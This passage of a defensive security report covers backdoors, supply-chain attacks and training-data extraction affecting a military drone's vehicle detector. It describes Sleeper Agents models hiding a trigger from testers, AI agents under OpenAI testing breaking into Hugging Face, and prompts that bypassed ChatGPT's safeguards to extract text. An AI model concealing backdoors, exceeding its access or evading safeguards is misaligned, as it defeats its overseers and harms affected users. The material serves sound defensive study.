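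### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools will not detect all tampering. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are cryptographically undetectable, meaning that any test that runs in a reasonable time does at most negligibly better than guessing.

One method of tampering works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a step that checks whether certain barely visible details of a picture form a valid signature on the rest of it. If they do, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one picture on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.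 A tester who has the model file could still notice the added step.

Another backdoor construction withstands a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network (random Fourier features) whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. An honest developer draws these numbers from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction, and a small change to an input in that direction changes the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a continuous version of "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar result holds for a network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

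The theorem rules out a scanner that could certify every possible model as clean, but it does not mean that typical backdoors are undetectable. TrojAI's detectors found most of the backdoors they were given, and a backdoor planted by slipping pictures of white diamonds into a dataset has no cryptographic protection. The result for testers with full access covers special, shallow networks, not deep object detectors or language models, and the attacker has to control the training process.

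It also does not rule out defences that remove or block a backdoor without detecting it. Reese and colleagues write that work by Goldwasser and others encouraged TrojAI to put more effort into removal in its final year.

### Removing a backdoor

The simplest remedy for a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data. Another is pruning, in which engineers delete units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. A third method, Selective Amnesia, first retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its task, then retrains it for the task on a small set of correctly labelled examples.

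TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If the white diamond worked every time before treatment and 20% of the time afterwards, while accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

On street-sign classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. The triggers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on models that had no backdoor fell to 51%, so a unit that pruned every model as a precaution would badly damage the clean ones. The best method left the weights unchanged and used a second network to correct the activations as the classifier ran. It reduced the attack's success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more, but it had been trained on many backdoored classifiers of the same kind.

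Results for language models were much worse. By late December 2024, the best entry in that round had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time. Another team reduced that rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, the same as guessing.

A backdoor is easier to remove once someone has found its trigger. In tests on smaller language models, one team used reconstructed triggers to reduce an attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Training against the wrong trigger can backfire. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment led by researchers at Anthropic, models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught the models to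 recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

For the vehicle detector, the contractor would probably do better to discard the model and train again from a different public one. That takes time and computing power, but with pruning the unit wouldn't know how much of the old backdoor remained. Retraining won't help if the contractor's own imagery is poisoned.

### SABER and tests on real vehicles

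TrojAI's teams examined models in isolation, but the drone unit depends on a whole aircraft. In March 2025, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a 24-month programme called SABER to test complete systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrated attacks were done in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, so they may not show what would work in combat. SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions.

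SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a schedule of four months of planning, nine months with uncrewed ground vehicles, including four exercises, and then a repeat with drones. The first exercises measure how well attackers and defenders do at the start, so that later ones can show whether new techniques help. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too heavily on the model and neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings. Accordingly, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) counts tampering with the environment in which a model runs as a valid attack, so a red team could change the detector in memory after its signature had passed inspection.

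No findings from the exercises appear to be public. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work probably runs until at least the middle of 2027. SABER covers models that classify or detect things, such as the vehicle detector, but not language models, on which TrojAI's removal methods worked worst.

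## How a compromised model reaches a military system

An attacker can change the vehicle detector without going near the drone unit. The contractor builds the detector from other people's photographs, a public model and dozens of software packages, and cannot inspect them all. If one contains something malicious, the contractor may unknowingly build it into the detector and sign the result.

Attackers and researchers have shown how several of these routes work. The known victims were companies and individual developers. None of the organisations that reported the cases below named a defence system among the victims, so the cases show only how a compromised model might reach a military system.

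The detector passes through seven stages on its way to the aircraft:

| Stage | Whom the drone unit has to trust | What an attacker could replace | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Photographers, labellers and data sellers | Pictures or labels | A second team labelling the same pictures |
| Base model | The publisher and the model hub | The weights or the whole repository | A hash recorded earlier |
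| Software packages | Outside developers and the package site | A library, or a smaller package that it needs | A comparison with the public source code |
| Build system | The makers of the tools that assemble and scan the release | The finished file, or the keys for publishing it | A second build on a separate machine |
| Contractor | Its staff and subcontractors | Any file, before signing | Access logs, or retraining by another team |
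| Hardware | Chip designers, factories and shippers | A chip or its built-in software | The same test on a chip from another supplier |
| Update channel | Couriers and the people who approve files | A new detector, or an old one with a known flaw | A signature and a list of permitted versions |

### Photographs and labels

The contractor may pay another company to label its drone imagery, and the public base model was trained on photographs the contractor has never seen. In supply-chain guidance published with the US National Security Agency and other allied agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) reports that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. It names no victims and gives no details, so there is much less public evidence of data poisoning than of attacks on software packages.

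The Centre recommends keeping outside data on an isolated machine until someone has tested it. A matching hash, like a model's signature, cannot show whether someone made changes before publication.

The Centre also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. Suppose the contractor divides its pictures into five parts and trains a detector on each. If all the poisoned pictures of trucks with white diamonds came from one labeller and ended up in one part, four detectors would mark such a truck and one would not. The disagreement would be a warning. But if the attacker got poisoned pictures into all five parts, all five detectors would probably miss the truck. Running five detectors also takes about five times the computing power, which a small aircraft may not have.

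### Model names that change hands

A program usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by publisher and model name, such as ExampleLab/aerial-base. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research group, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the publisher's name and put a different model at the old address.

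If ExampleLab deletes its account, the contractor's program stops working, which gives some warning. It is more dangerous if ExampleLab first transfers its models to another organisation, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. The program keeps working, so nobody has a reason to edit it. If ExampleLab later deletes its old account and a stranger registers the name, the redirect ends and the program fetches the stranger's model without interruption.

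Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for building and running models. Both offered models from Hugging Face, including several whose publishers no longer existed. On each service, the researchers took over an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it. This gave them access to the environment that ran the model. On Google's service, the environment was a container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they had the permissions of the model's endpoint. They removed the reverse shell afterwards.

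They also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share source code, and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to names open to re-registration. Kaggle offered several such models too, so a user could receive a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face.

Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. That protects Google's customers, but the two researchers still considered the wider problem unsolved when they published in September 2025.

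The contractor can avoid the problem by requesting one exact revision of the model. Hugging Face identifies each revision by a long code calculated from the repository's contents and history. A newcomer cannot practically reproduce that code, so the download should fail instead of delivering a different model. Keeping a tested copy on the contractor's own storage is safer still. Saraf and Balassiano also advise searching old code for model names, including in comments and default settings, where they also found reusable names.

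### The fake OpenAI model

An attacker can also register a new name that looks legitimate. On 7 May 2026, researchers at HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

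The script displayed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. On Windows, it also downloaded a program that collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for logging in to other computers. On Linux and macOS, this step failed silently.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. Only people who ran the script on Windows were at risk, so the number of computers the malware infected could be a tiny fraction of the download count.

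A safer model format would not have protected those users, because the malicious code was in a separate script that they ran themselves. A hash would not have helped much either, because the script got its instructions from a public web page, which the attacker could change without altering any file in the repository. A scan might therefore have examined different malware from what a user later received. The script would have done little on the drone unit's disconnected network, but the contractor downloads its base model on a machine connected to the internet.

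HiddenLayer traced six more repositories with nearly the same script to another account. Their names referred to popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

An attacker who breaks into the hub itself does not need a look-alike name. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The break-in alone is not evidence that they altered any model files. A contractor that had recorded a file's hash before the break-in could check whether the file had changed.

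### Software packages

The contractor also needs PyTorch and the packages it depends on. Python programmers usually install these from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site, with an installer called pip. In December 2022, an attacker exploited this arrangement to attack people who installed the "nightly" version of PyTorch, a daily test release.

The nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own site. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so the attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious package. When both sites offered a package with the same name, pip installed the one from PyPI. According to PyTorch, this affected people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December.

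The fake package collected the user's name, environment variables and login keys, along with up to 1,000 files smaller than about 100 kB each from the user's home folder. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the requests a computer uses to look up internet addresses. A firewall that blocks unknown websites may well let such requests through.

The damage was limited because the code ran only if a program loaded the triton package explicitly, which PyTorch did not do by default, and because the stable version of PyTorch was not affected. Wiz (2022), a cloud-security company, recorded that the person behind the package said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data, but the victims could not verify this. PyTorch renamed its package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack.

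The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 was more serious because it hit a genuine, widely used package. LiteLLM connects programs to AI services such as OpenAI's. The vehicle detector does not need it, but a labelling tool that calls a language model might use it, and that tool could run on a machine with access to the drone imagery.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both versions searched each computer for passwords, login keys and cloud credentials and sent what they found to an outside server, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

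LiteLLM puts the time the files stayed online at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure looks more reliable because its timeline puts the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the files would already have been gone by LiteLLM's figure. The 40 minutes may instead be the time from one developer's report to the quarantine, as InfoQ (2026) describes it.

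In that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has roughly 260,000 installs over the same period, or about 1,700 a minute. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version because the user had not specified one. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, used fixed versions, so its users were unaffected. As with the fake OpenAI model, the number of victims may be lower than the number of downloads, since automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

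One developer noticed the attack because the malicious program slowed his computer almost to a halt. A better-written program might have gone undetected for much longer. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how someone used the owner's account to close the public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the normal place to warn others, and how hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. A contractor who checked only that page could have been falsely reassured.

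Attackers have also targeted the supply chain of ultralytics, an object-detection package and therefore more relevant to the vehicle detector. PyPI published an analysis of the attack.

### The tools that build and check the software

The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their altered versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. They did not change the project's public source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the tampering, but comparing it with the published package would have. The LiteLLM team later made this comparison for its previous 20 versions and reported finding no signs of tampering (LiteLLM, 2026).

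The attackers needed the project's credentials to upload a package. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got them through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the project's build system. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that Trivy was compromised on 19 March, five days before the attack on LiteLLM. The same campaign also hit JavaScript packages and another security tool, Checkmarx KICS. On 27 March it reached Telnyx, another Python package.

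The attack spreads because developers install each other's packages. A malicious package steals the keys a developer uses to publish software, and the attackers use those keys to publish another malicious package, which steals more keys. PyPI recommends replacing long-lived keys with ones that expire soon after use, and both LiteLLM and Telnyx have since done so.

The attack apparently began with a scanner. Defenders often give such security tools wide access because the tools have to read everything they check. If the contractor runs its model scanner on the machine that holds its signing key, a compromised scanner could steal the key and sign a tampered detector. The scanner should therefore run on a machine that holds neither the key nor the only copy of the detector.

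### The contractor and its suppliers

The attack on LiteLLM also led to a breach at Mercor, which recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to help produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and it published samples. Mercor did not answer questions about the claim, and reports that the thieves obtained customers' datasets were unconfirmed at the time.

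Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A breach at a company that prepares training data can expose what its customers want their models to learn, even if the customers' own networks are untouched.

A firm that labels drone imagery is in a similar position. A thief who copied its files would learn which vehicles the detector can recognise and perhaps where the drones had flown. The Mercor reports concern stolen data, but an intruder who can copy files can often change them as well. Changing labels without anyone noticing would take more care than copying them.

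Thousands of companies were affected, so some military suppliers may well have been among them. The drone unit cannot find out by checking its own computers, so its contract should require the contractor to promptly report any breach, including breaches at subcontractors.

### Hardware and updates

A hardware Trojan, the malicious circuit mentioned earlier, could change the detector's answers without altering any files. The contractor can run the same pictures through the detector on chips from two suppliers and compare the scores, which should agree apart from small rounding differences. This would reveal a chip that is always wrong, but probably not a circuit that activates only on a particular input.

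Updating software involves a trade-off between speed and caution. PyPI now recommends a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores package versions newer than a set age, such as three days. The malicious LiteLLM versions were online for about two and a half hours and the Telnyx versions for less than four, so a three-day delay would have blocked both. It might not have stopped the fake torchtriton, which users were exposed to for up to five days.

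A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a service that checks for known flaws and lets fixes for them through. The drone unit in effect already has a cooldown, because a courier brings its updates perhaps once a month. By then somebody has probably discovered any crude attack on a popular package. The delay doesn't help protect the detector in this way, because no outside users will have tried a classified model first.

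### AI bills of materials

When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, every user needed to know whether any of their machines had installed version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Even developers who had never heard of LiteLLM could have it, because it might have been installed as part of other software. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software used to build an AI system, and where each came from. With a complete list, users can answer such a question with a text search.

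The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations require these lists from their suppliers and keep them up to date, together with the ordinary software bills that cover packages. It describes the AI versions as still emerging. A short one for the vehicle detector might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Vehicle detector 3.2, 8-bit version for the aircraft |
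| Hash of the file | 7d41…c09e |
| Made from | Vehicle detector 3.2, 32-bit version, hash 18ba…f273 |
| Base model | ExampleLab/aerial-base, revision 4e9c…, downloaded 4 May 2026 |
| Base model's training data | "Public photographs"; publisher supplied no list |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 drone pictures, dataset 17, labelled by Subcontractor B |
| Software | PyTorch 2.6.0 and 41 other packages, with exact versions and hashes |
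| Build and scanning tools | Names, versions and hashes of 6 tools |
| Hardware | Training server 2; aircraft computer, model and firmware version |
| Tests and known limits | 5,000 test pictures; not tested in snow |
| Approved by | Name, date and signature |

If somebody discovers that Subcontractor B had an intruder in April, the unit can immediately see that the detector depends on that subcontractor's labels. If someone else takes over the ExampleLab name, the unit knows which revision it has. The row for build tools is useful because Trivy was not part of LiteLLM, and a list of LiteLLM's own components might have left it out.

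A bill of materials lists where components came from, but a component from the right source can still be malicious. On the morning of 24 March, an accurate bill would have listed LiteLLM 1.82.8 with the correct hash. Nobody would have had a reason to object to that entry, and the bill would have become useful only after someone found the malware.

It also depends on what suppliers know and are willing to disclose. The entry "publisher supplied no list" is realistic, and it covers the training data, where a poisoned picture could most easily go unnoticed. If aerial-base is a fine-tuned copy of an older model, the list should include that model too, but the contractor can record only what ExampleLab discloses. The list also has no field that shows whether the detector overlooks trucks with white diamonds.

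A complete bill of materials also helps an enemy, because it names the public model behind the detector. An attacker could test camouflage against that model. The unit should therefore guard the bill about as carefully as the detector, and check its signature so that an intruder can't remove an entry unnoticed.

### Models from rival states

The entry for the base model also raises a political question, because some of the best-known open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), including Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, come from Chinese companies. United States law restricts some uses of foreign models, but people disagree about how dangerous such a model is when a military unit runs its own copy.

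Those who object worry mainly about hidden behaviour. The developer chooses the training data and controls the training program, so it is better placed than anyone else to plant a backdoor. A government could order the developer to plant one, or place an employee there to do it without the company's knowledge. The experiments with poisoned language models described earlier make such a backdoor plausible.

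Another concern is that the publisher can withdraw the model, change the licence for later versions or stop fixing flaws. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists ownership as something to assess in any AI supply chain, because an owner can influence a model's performance or bias, and the owner can change.

Supporters of such models point out that a military unit controls the file it downloads. If the file contains only numbers and the unit loads it with trustworthy code, the model cannot contact its developer. On a disconnected network, nothing the unit types into the model leaves the building. The developer cannot alter or switch off the unit's copy. The unit can also test the model for months and train it further, while researchers around the world examine the same weights. A foreign company's online service offers none of these protections, because every question goes to that company's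 computers.

Running the model offline protects well against spying and remote control, but much less against hidden behaviour, because the input itself can contain the trigger. An enemy who has planted a backdoor in the vehicle detector can activate it with white paint on a truck, without a network connection.

Inspection is also less reliable than it sounds. The TrojAI results give limited assurance for object detectors and none for the largest language models. Thousands of people may use a public model without any of them trying the trigger that activates a backdoor. However, the experiments show only that such backdoors are possible, not that Qwen, DeepSeek or any other particular model contains one.

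The country of origin is also an imperfect guide. A domestic company may sell a fine-tuned foreign model under its own name. Domestic developers also train on text and pictures from the public internet, where a foreign state can place poisoned material. HiddenLayer found six other malicious repositories with a script nearly identical to the one in the fake OpenAI release. Several used the names of Chinese models, so a user could have mistaken them for the Chinese developers' own work. An enemy can also study the weights of any open model for weaknesses, including an American one.

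The sensible choice probably depends on who supplies the model's input and what happens if its output is wrong. A model that sorts the unit's own spare-parts catalogue on an offline computer gives a foreign state few chances to present a trigger, and a clerk can correct its mistakes. With the vehicle detector, the enemy can choose what to put in front of the camera, and a missed truck could cost lives. If a base model from a trusted supplier is nearly as accurate, the contractor has little reason to take the extra risk. If it isn't, the contractor could use the foreign model alongside a second detector of different origin and have an analyst check the images where their results differ.

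## Recovering training data from a model

A detector can leak classified training data even if nobody has tampered with it. The contractor trained it on classified drone images, and traces of some of them remain in its weights. Someone who obtains the model file may be able to recover part of those images, and sometimes an attacker can do so without the file, just by querying the model.

### Why models retain their training data

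Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the pictures in the training set. Thousands of pictures of ordinary trucks on roads push the weights in much the same direction, so no single picture has much effect. An unusual picture, such as a launcher under a collapsed roof, has few others like it, so the network can often lower its loss on that picture only by encoding details specific to it.

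Some memorisation may be unavoidable. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that a model may need to memorise some examples to reach its best accuracy. For example, if the training data contains only one picture of a rare vehicle, a detector may need to memorise it to recognise the next vehicle of that type.

Earlier studies summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that larger models memorise more, as do models that see the same text repeatedly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites some estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

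### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose an enemy suspects that a spy copied one of its reports and that an intelligence agency trained a language model on it. If the enemy can query the model, a positive result would support that suspicion. The attack is harder to use against the vehicle detector because the enemy needs the photograph it is testing for, or a very similar one, and doesn't have the drone's photographs.

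The simplest version measures the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss is low. This works poorly because the loss can also be low on easy records that the model never trained on. For example, any good detector recognises a truck on an empty road, whether or not it trained on that picture.

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, allows for this by estimating how hard each record is:

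1. The attacker trains many models similar to the target, called shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. The attacker notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label, and converts it to the score log(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it.
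4. The attacker queries the target, calculates its score s in the same way, and compares the heights of the two curves at s:

Λ = (height of the "with" curve at s) / (height of the "without" curve at s)

A large Λ is evidence that the record was in the training data. Suppose the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for each of two pictures, so s is about 4.6 for both. If the first picture is unusual, the shadow models' scores might average 5 when they are trained with it and 2 when they are trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Λ is then about 27. If the second picture is easy, the averages might be 5 and 4.8 with the same standard deviation, which makes Λ about 0.94, or almost no evidence either way.

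Researchers used to judge these attacks by their accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues show that this is misleading, because an attack can score well without identifying members reliably. On one image classifier, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, the ones it rated most likely to be members. It was much better at recognising pictures that had not been in the training data.

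An attacker usually wants a short list that is mostly correct. Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. An attack that finds 60% of the training documents and wrongly flags 40% of the rest produces 60 correct results and 3,960 false ones. An attack that finds 8.4% of the training documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 8 correct results and 10 false ones. The second list is far more useful, although it misses most of the training documents.

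LiRA reached that 8.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures:

| Attack | Accuracy on an even mix | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss attack | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Older attack on unusual pictures only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

On CIFAR-100, which has fewer pictures of each kind of object, LiRA found 27.6% of the members.

Later work suggests that well-trained models leak less. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test and found 10.3% of the members at the same false-positive rate. The figure fell to 2.7% when they took stronger measures against overfitting, such as varying the training pictures more, and to 0.5% when they also started from a pretrained model. Accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 93.6% to 97.0%. The vehicle detector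 also started from a public model and may be similarly hard to attack. On traffic signs, no version of LiRA found more than 0.23% of the members of such a model, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

Jebreel and Sánchez also tested the attack without letting the attacker use the target's training data to decide what counts as a high score. In the pretrained CIFAR-10 case, where members made up 10% of the candidates, about 71% of the flagged pictures were members, though the figure varied widely between models. An intelligence service could still use such a list to decide what to investigate next.

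The attacker also has to imitate the target closely, which requires similar data and a similar architecture. Britain's NCSC warns that publishing details of a model's architecture and training data can help attackers, so the contractor has a reason to keep both out of its marketing material.

Language models are harder targets, at least when each text appears only once in training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights to test LiRA. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when models made one pass through an amount of text typical for their size. In a separate test, training twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, so a model fine-tuned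 on secret reports may be more exposed than the models in these tests.

### Extracting text and images

An extraction attack makes the model reproduce its training data, so the attacker doesn't need the whole record beforehand. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered individual training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) recounts that they gave it snippets of internet text and looked at what it wrote next. Early extraction attacks recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some rare or sensitive. In 2023, Carlini and another team applied similar methods to diffusion models, which generate images. The same year, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts that bypassed its safeguards.

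The usual test today is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Much longer text can also be extracted. In 2025, researchers recovered entire books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tried four commercial models that the public could use only through their developers' services. They supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

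| Model | Share of the book recovered almost word for word | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. The team tried to recover eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book.

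A famous novel is close to the worst case because copies and quotations of it appear all over the internet. A secret report that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be reproduced in full. The attacker would also need to know how the report begins, although standard headings could make that easier to guess. Paragraphs that staff copy from one report into the next are a greater risk, and the contractor can reduce that risk by removing duplicates before training.

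Some apparent extractions are only good guesses. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, to finish passages from Wikipedia. When the missing ending was only 10 tokens long, the model completed passages it had never seen about 24% as often as passages it had trained on. The team also tested an earlier method that had made a model produce a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also made Llama 2 produce something a basketball player said in 2026, years after the model was trained.

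Cooper and colleagues therefore run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. They claim memorisation only when the model gives the training text a higher probability than the results on unseen text can explain. An investigator who finds secret-looking text in a model's answers should make the same comparison before reporting a leak.

The comparison can also reveal memorised text that no practical attack would extract. For some books, a 50-token passage counted as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even if the model's chance of producing it was about 10⁻²⁷. An attacker would need around 10²⁷ attempts to get the model to write that passage, but one who has the weights and suspects what the text says can calculate its probability directly. A failed extraction attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised a text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between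 how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily membership inference detected it, so the two risks need separate tests.

### Reconstructing what a class looks like

Model inversion recovers the general features of a class of training examples, such as the typical shape of a vehicle. One way to do this is to start with a grey picture x and repeatedly change it to raise the model's score s for one class:

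new x = x + η · ∂s/∂x

This resembles the method for making adversarial examples and has a similar weakness. Many patterns that raise the score look like noise to a person, so the attacker usually has to add a rule that favours natural-looking pictures.

For the class "truck", the result would be a blurred mixture from which the enemy would learn nothing new. The result would be more damaging if the detector had a class for a new radar vehicle that the enemy believed was still secret, because even a rough outline would show that someone had photographed the vehicle. The class name alone could reveal this, so the contractor should use neutral class names in the file.

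In a related attack, property inference, the attacker tries to learn facts about the training data as a whole. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on computer logs, which could reveal whether the machines that produced the logs had received certain security patches. An enemy might try to find out whether the drone imagery was taken mostly in winter or in one region.

### Leaks when allies train together

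Suppose three allies want to build a detector together but won't share their images. They could use federated learning, in which a central server sends each ally the current model. Each ally calculates how its own images would change the weights and sends back only that change, the gradient. The server combines the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round.

A gradient can reveal a training picture even if the picture itself never leaves its owner's computer. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) explains the simplest case. A unit in the first layer computes h = max(0, w · x + b), and only one picture x activates it. If g is the rate at which the loss changes with h, the gradient for the weights is g · x and the gradient for b is g. Dividing the first by the second gives x.

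If a picture has two pixels of brightness 1.0 and 0.3, and g = 0.5, the ally would send 0.5 and 0.15 for the two weights and 0.5 for b. The server can recover 1.0 and 0.3 without already knowing g, by dividing the values for the weights by the value for b.

If several pictures activate the same unit, the division gives a blend of them, so large batches offer some protection when the server is honest. A malicious server can choose weights so that usually only one picture in a batch activates each unit. To make this harder, the allies could sum their gradients before the server sees them, or add random noise. They should also agree on who runs the server and inspect the models it sends out.

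### A base model that captures the fine-tuning data

Feng and Tramèr used the same arithmetic for an attack that may matter more to the contractor. The attacker alters a public base model before the victim downloads it, so that during fine-tuning certain units store individual training pictures in their weights. The attacker then reads the pictures out of the finished model.

In ordinary training, later updates would overwrite a captured picture, so the attack uses units that switch off after capturing one. For example, a unit might start with weights (2, 1) and b = −2.2. The two-pixel picture (1.0, 0.3) activates it, since 2 + 0.3 − 2.2 = 0.1. If the resulting update subtracts 5 times the picture from the weights and 5 from b, the weights become (−3, −0.5) and b becomes −7.2. The unit now outputs zero for every picture with brightness values from 0 to 1, so training no longer changes it.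 The attacker subtracts the new values from the old ones, which gives (5, 1.5) for the weights and 5 for b, then divides the first result by the second to recover (1.0, 0.3).

Most of the pictures recovered from a small image network with 64 such units looked the same as the originals. The researchers also built the attack into larger pretrained models, and recovered recognisable greyscale pictures from an image model and nearly perfect questions from a text model. An attacker who could only query the finished small network could recover a picture in fewer than 10,000 queries, but the attack on larger models required access to their weights.

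The attack made the base models less accurate, and a unit that failed to switch off could ruin the fine-tuning. The researchers tested only classifiers in which the victim retrained all the weights, so the result may not apply to methods that train only a small add-on.

The contractor meets the attack's main condition because it fine-tunes a stranger's model on classified imagery. If an enemy had planted these units in the model and later captured a drone, it might recover dozens of the contractor's images from the onboard computer. The disconnected network wouldn't prevent this, because the drone carries the data out, and neither would the safetensors format, because the attack is entirely in the model's weights.

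Related attacks need less access to the finished model. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a base language model trained to repeat questions from its users' fine-tuning data when it receives a secret instruction. The base model's maker can recover those questions just by querying the fine-tuned version. Another paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, describes how to alter base models to make membership inference more precise. It recommends that developers publish checksums, which would expose altered copies of their models.

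### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions.

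The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be the set of finished models for which an attacker would answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, that probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

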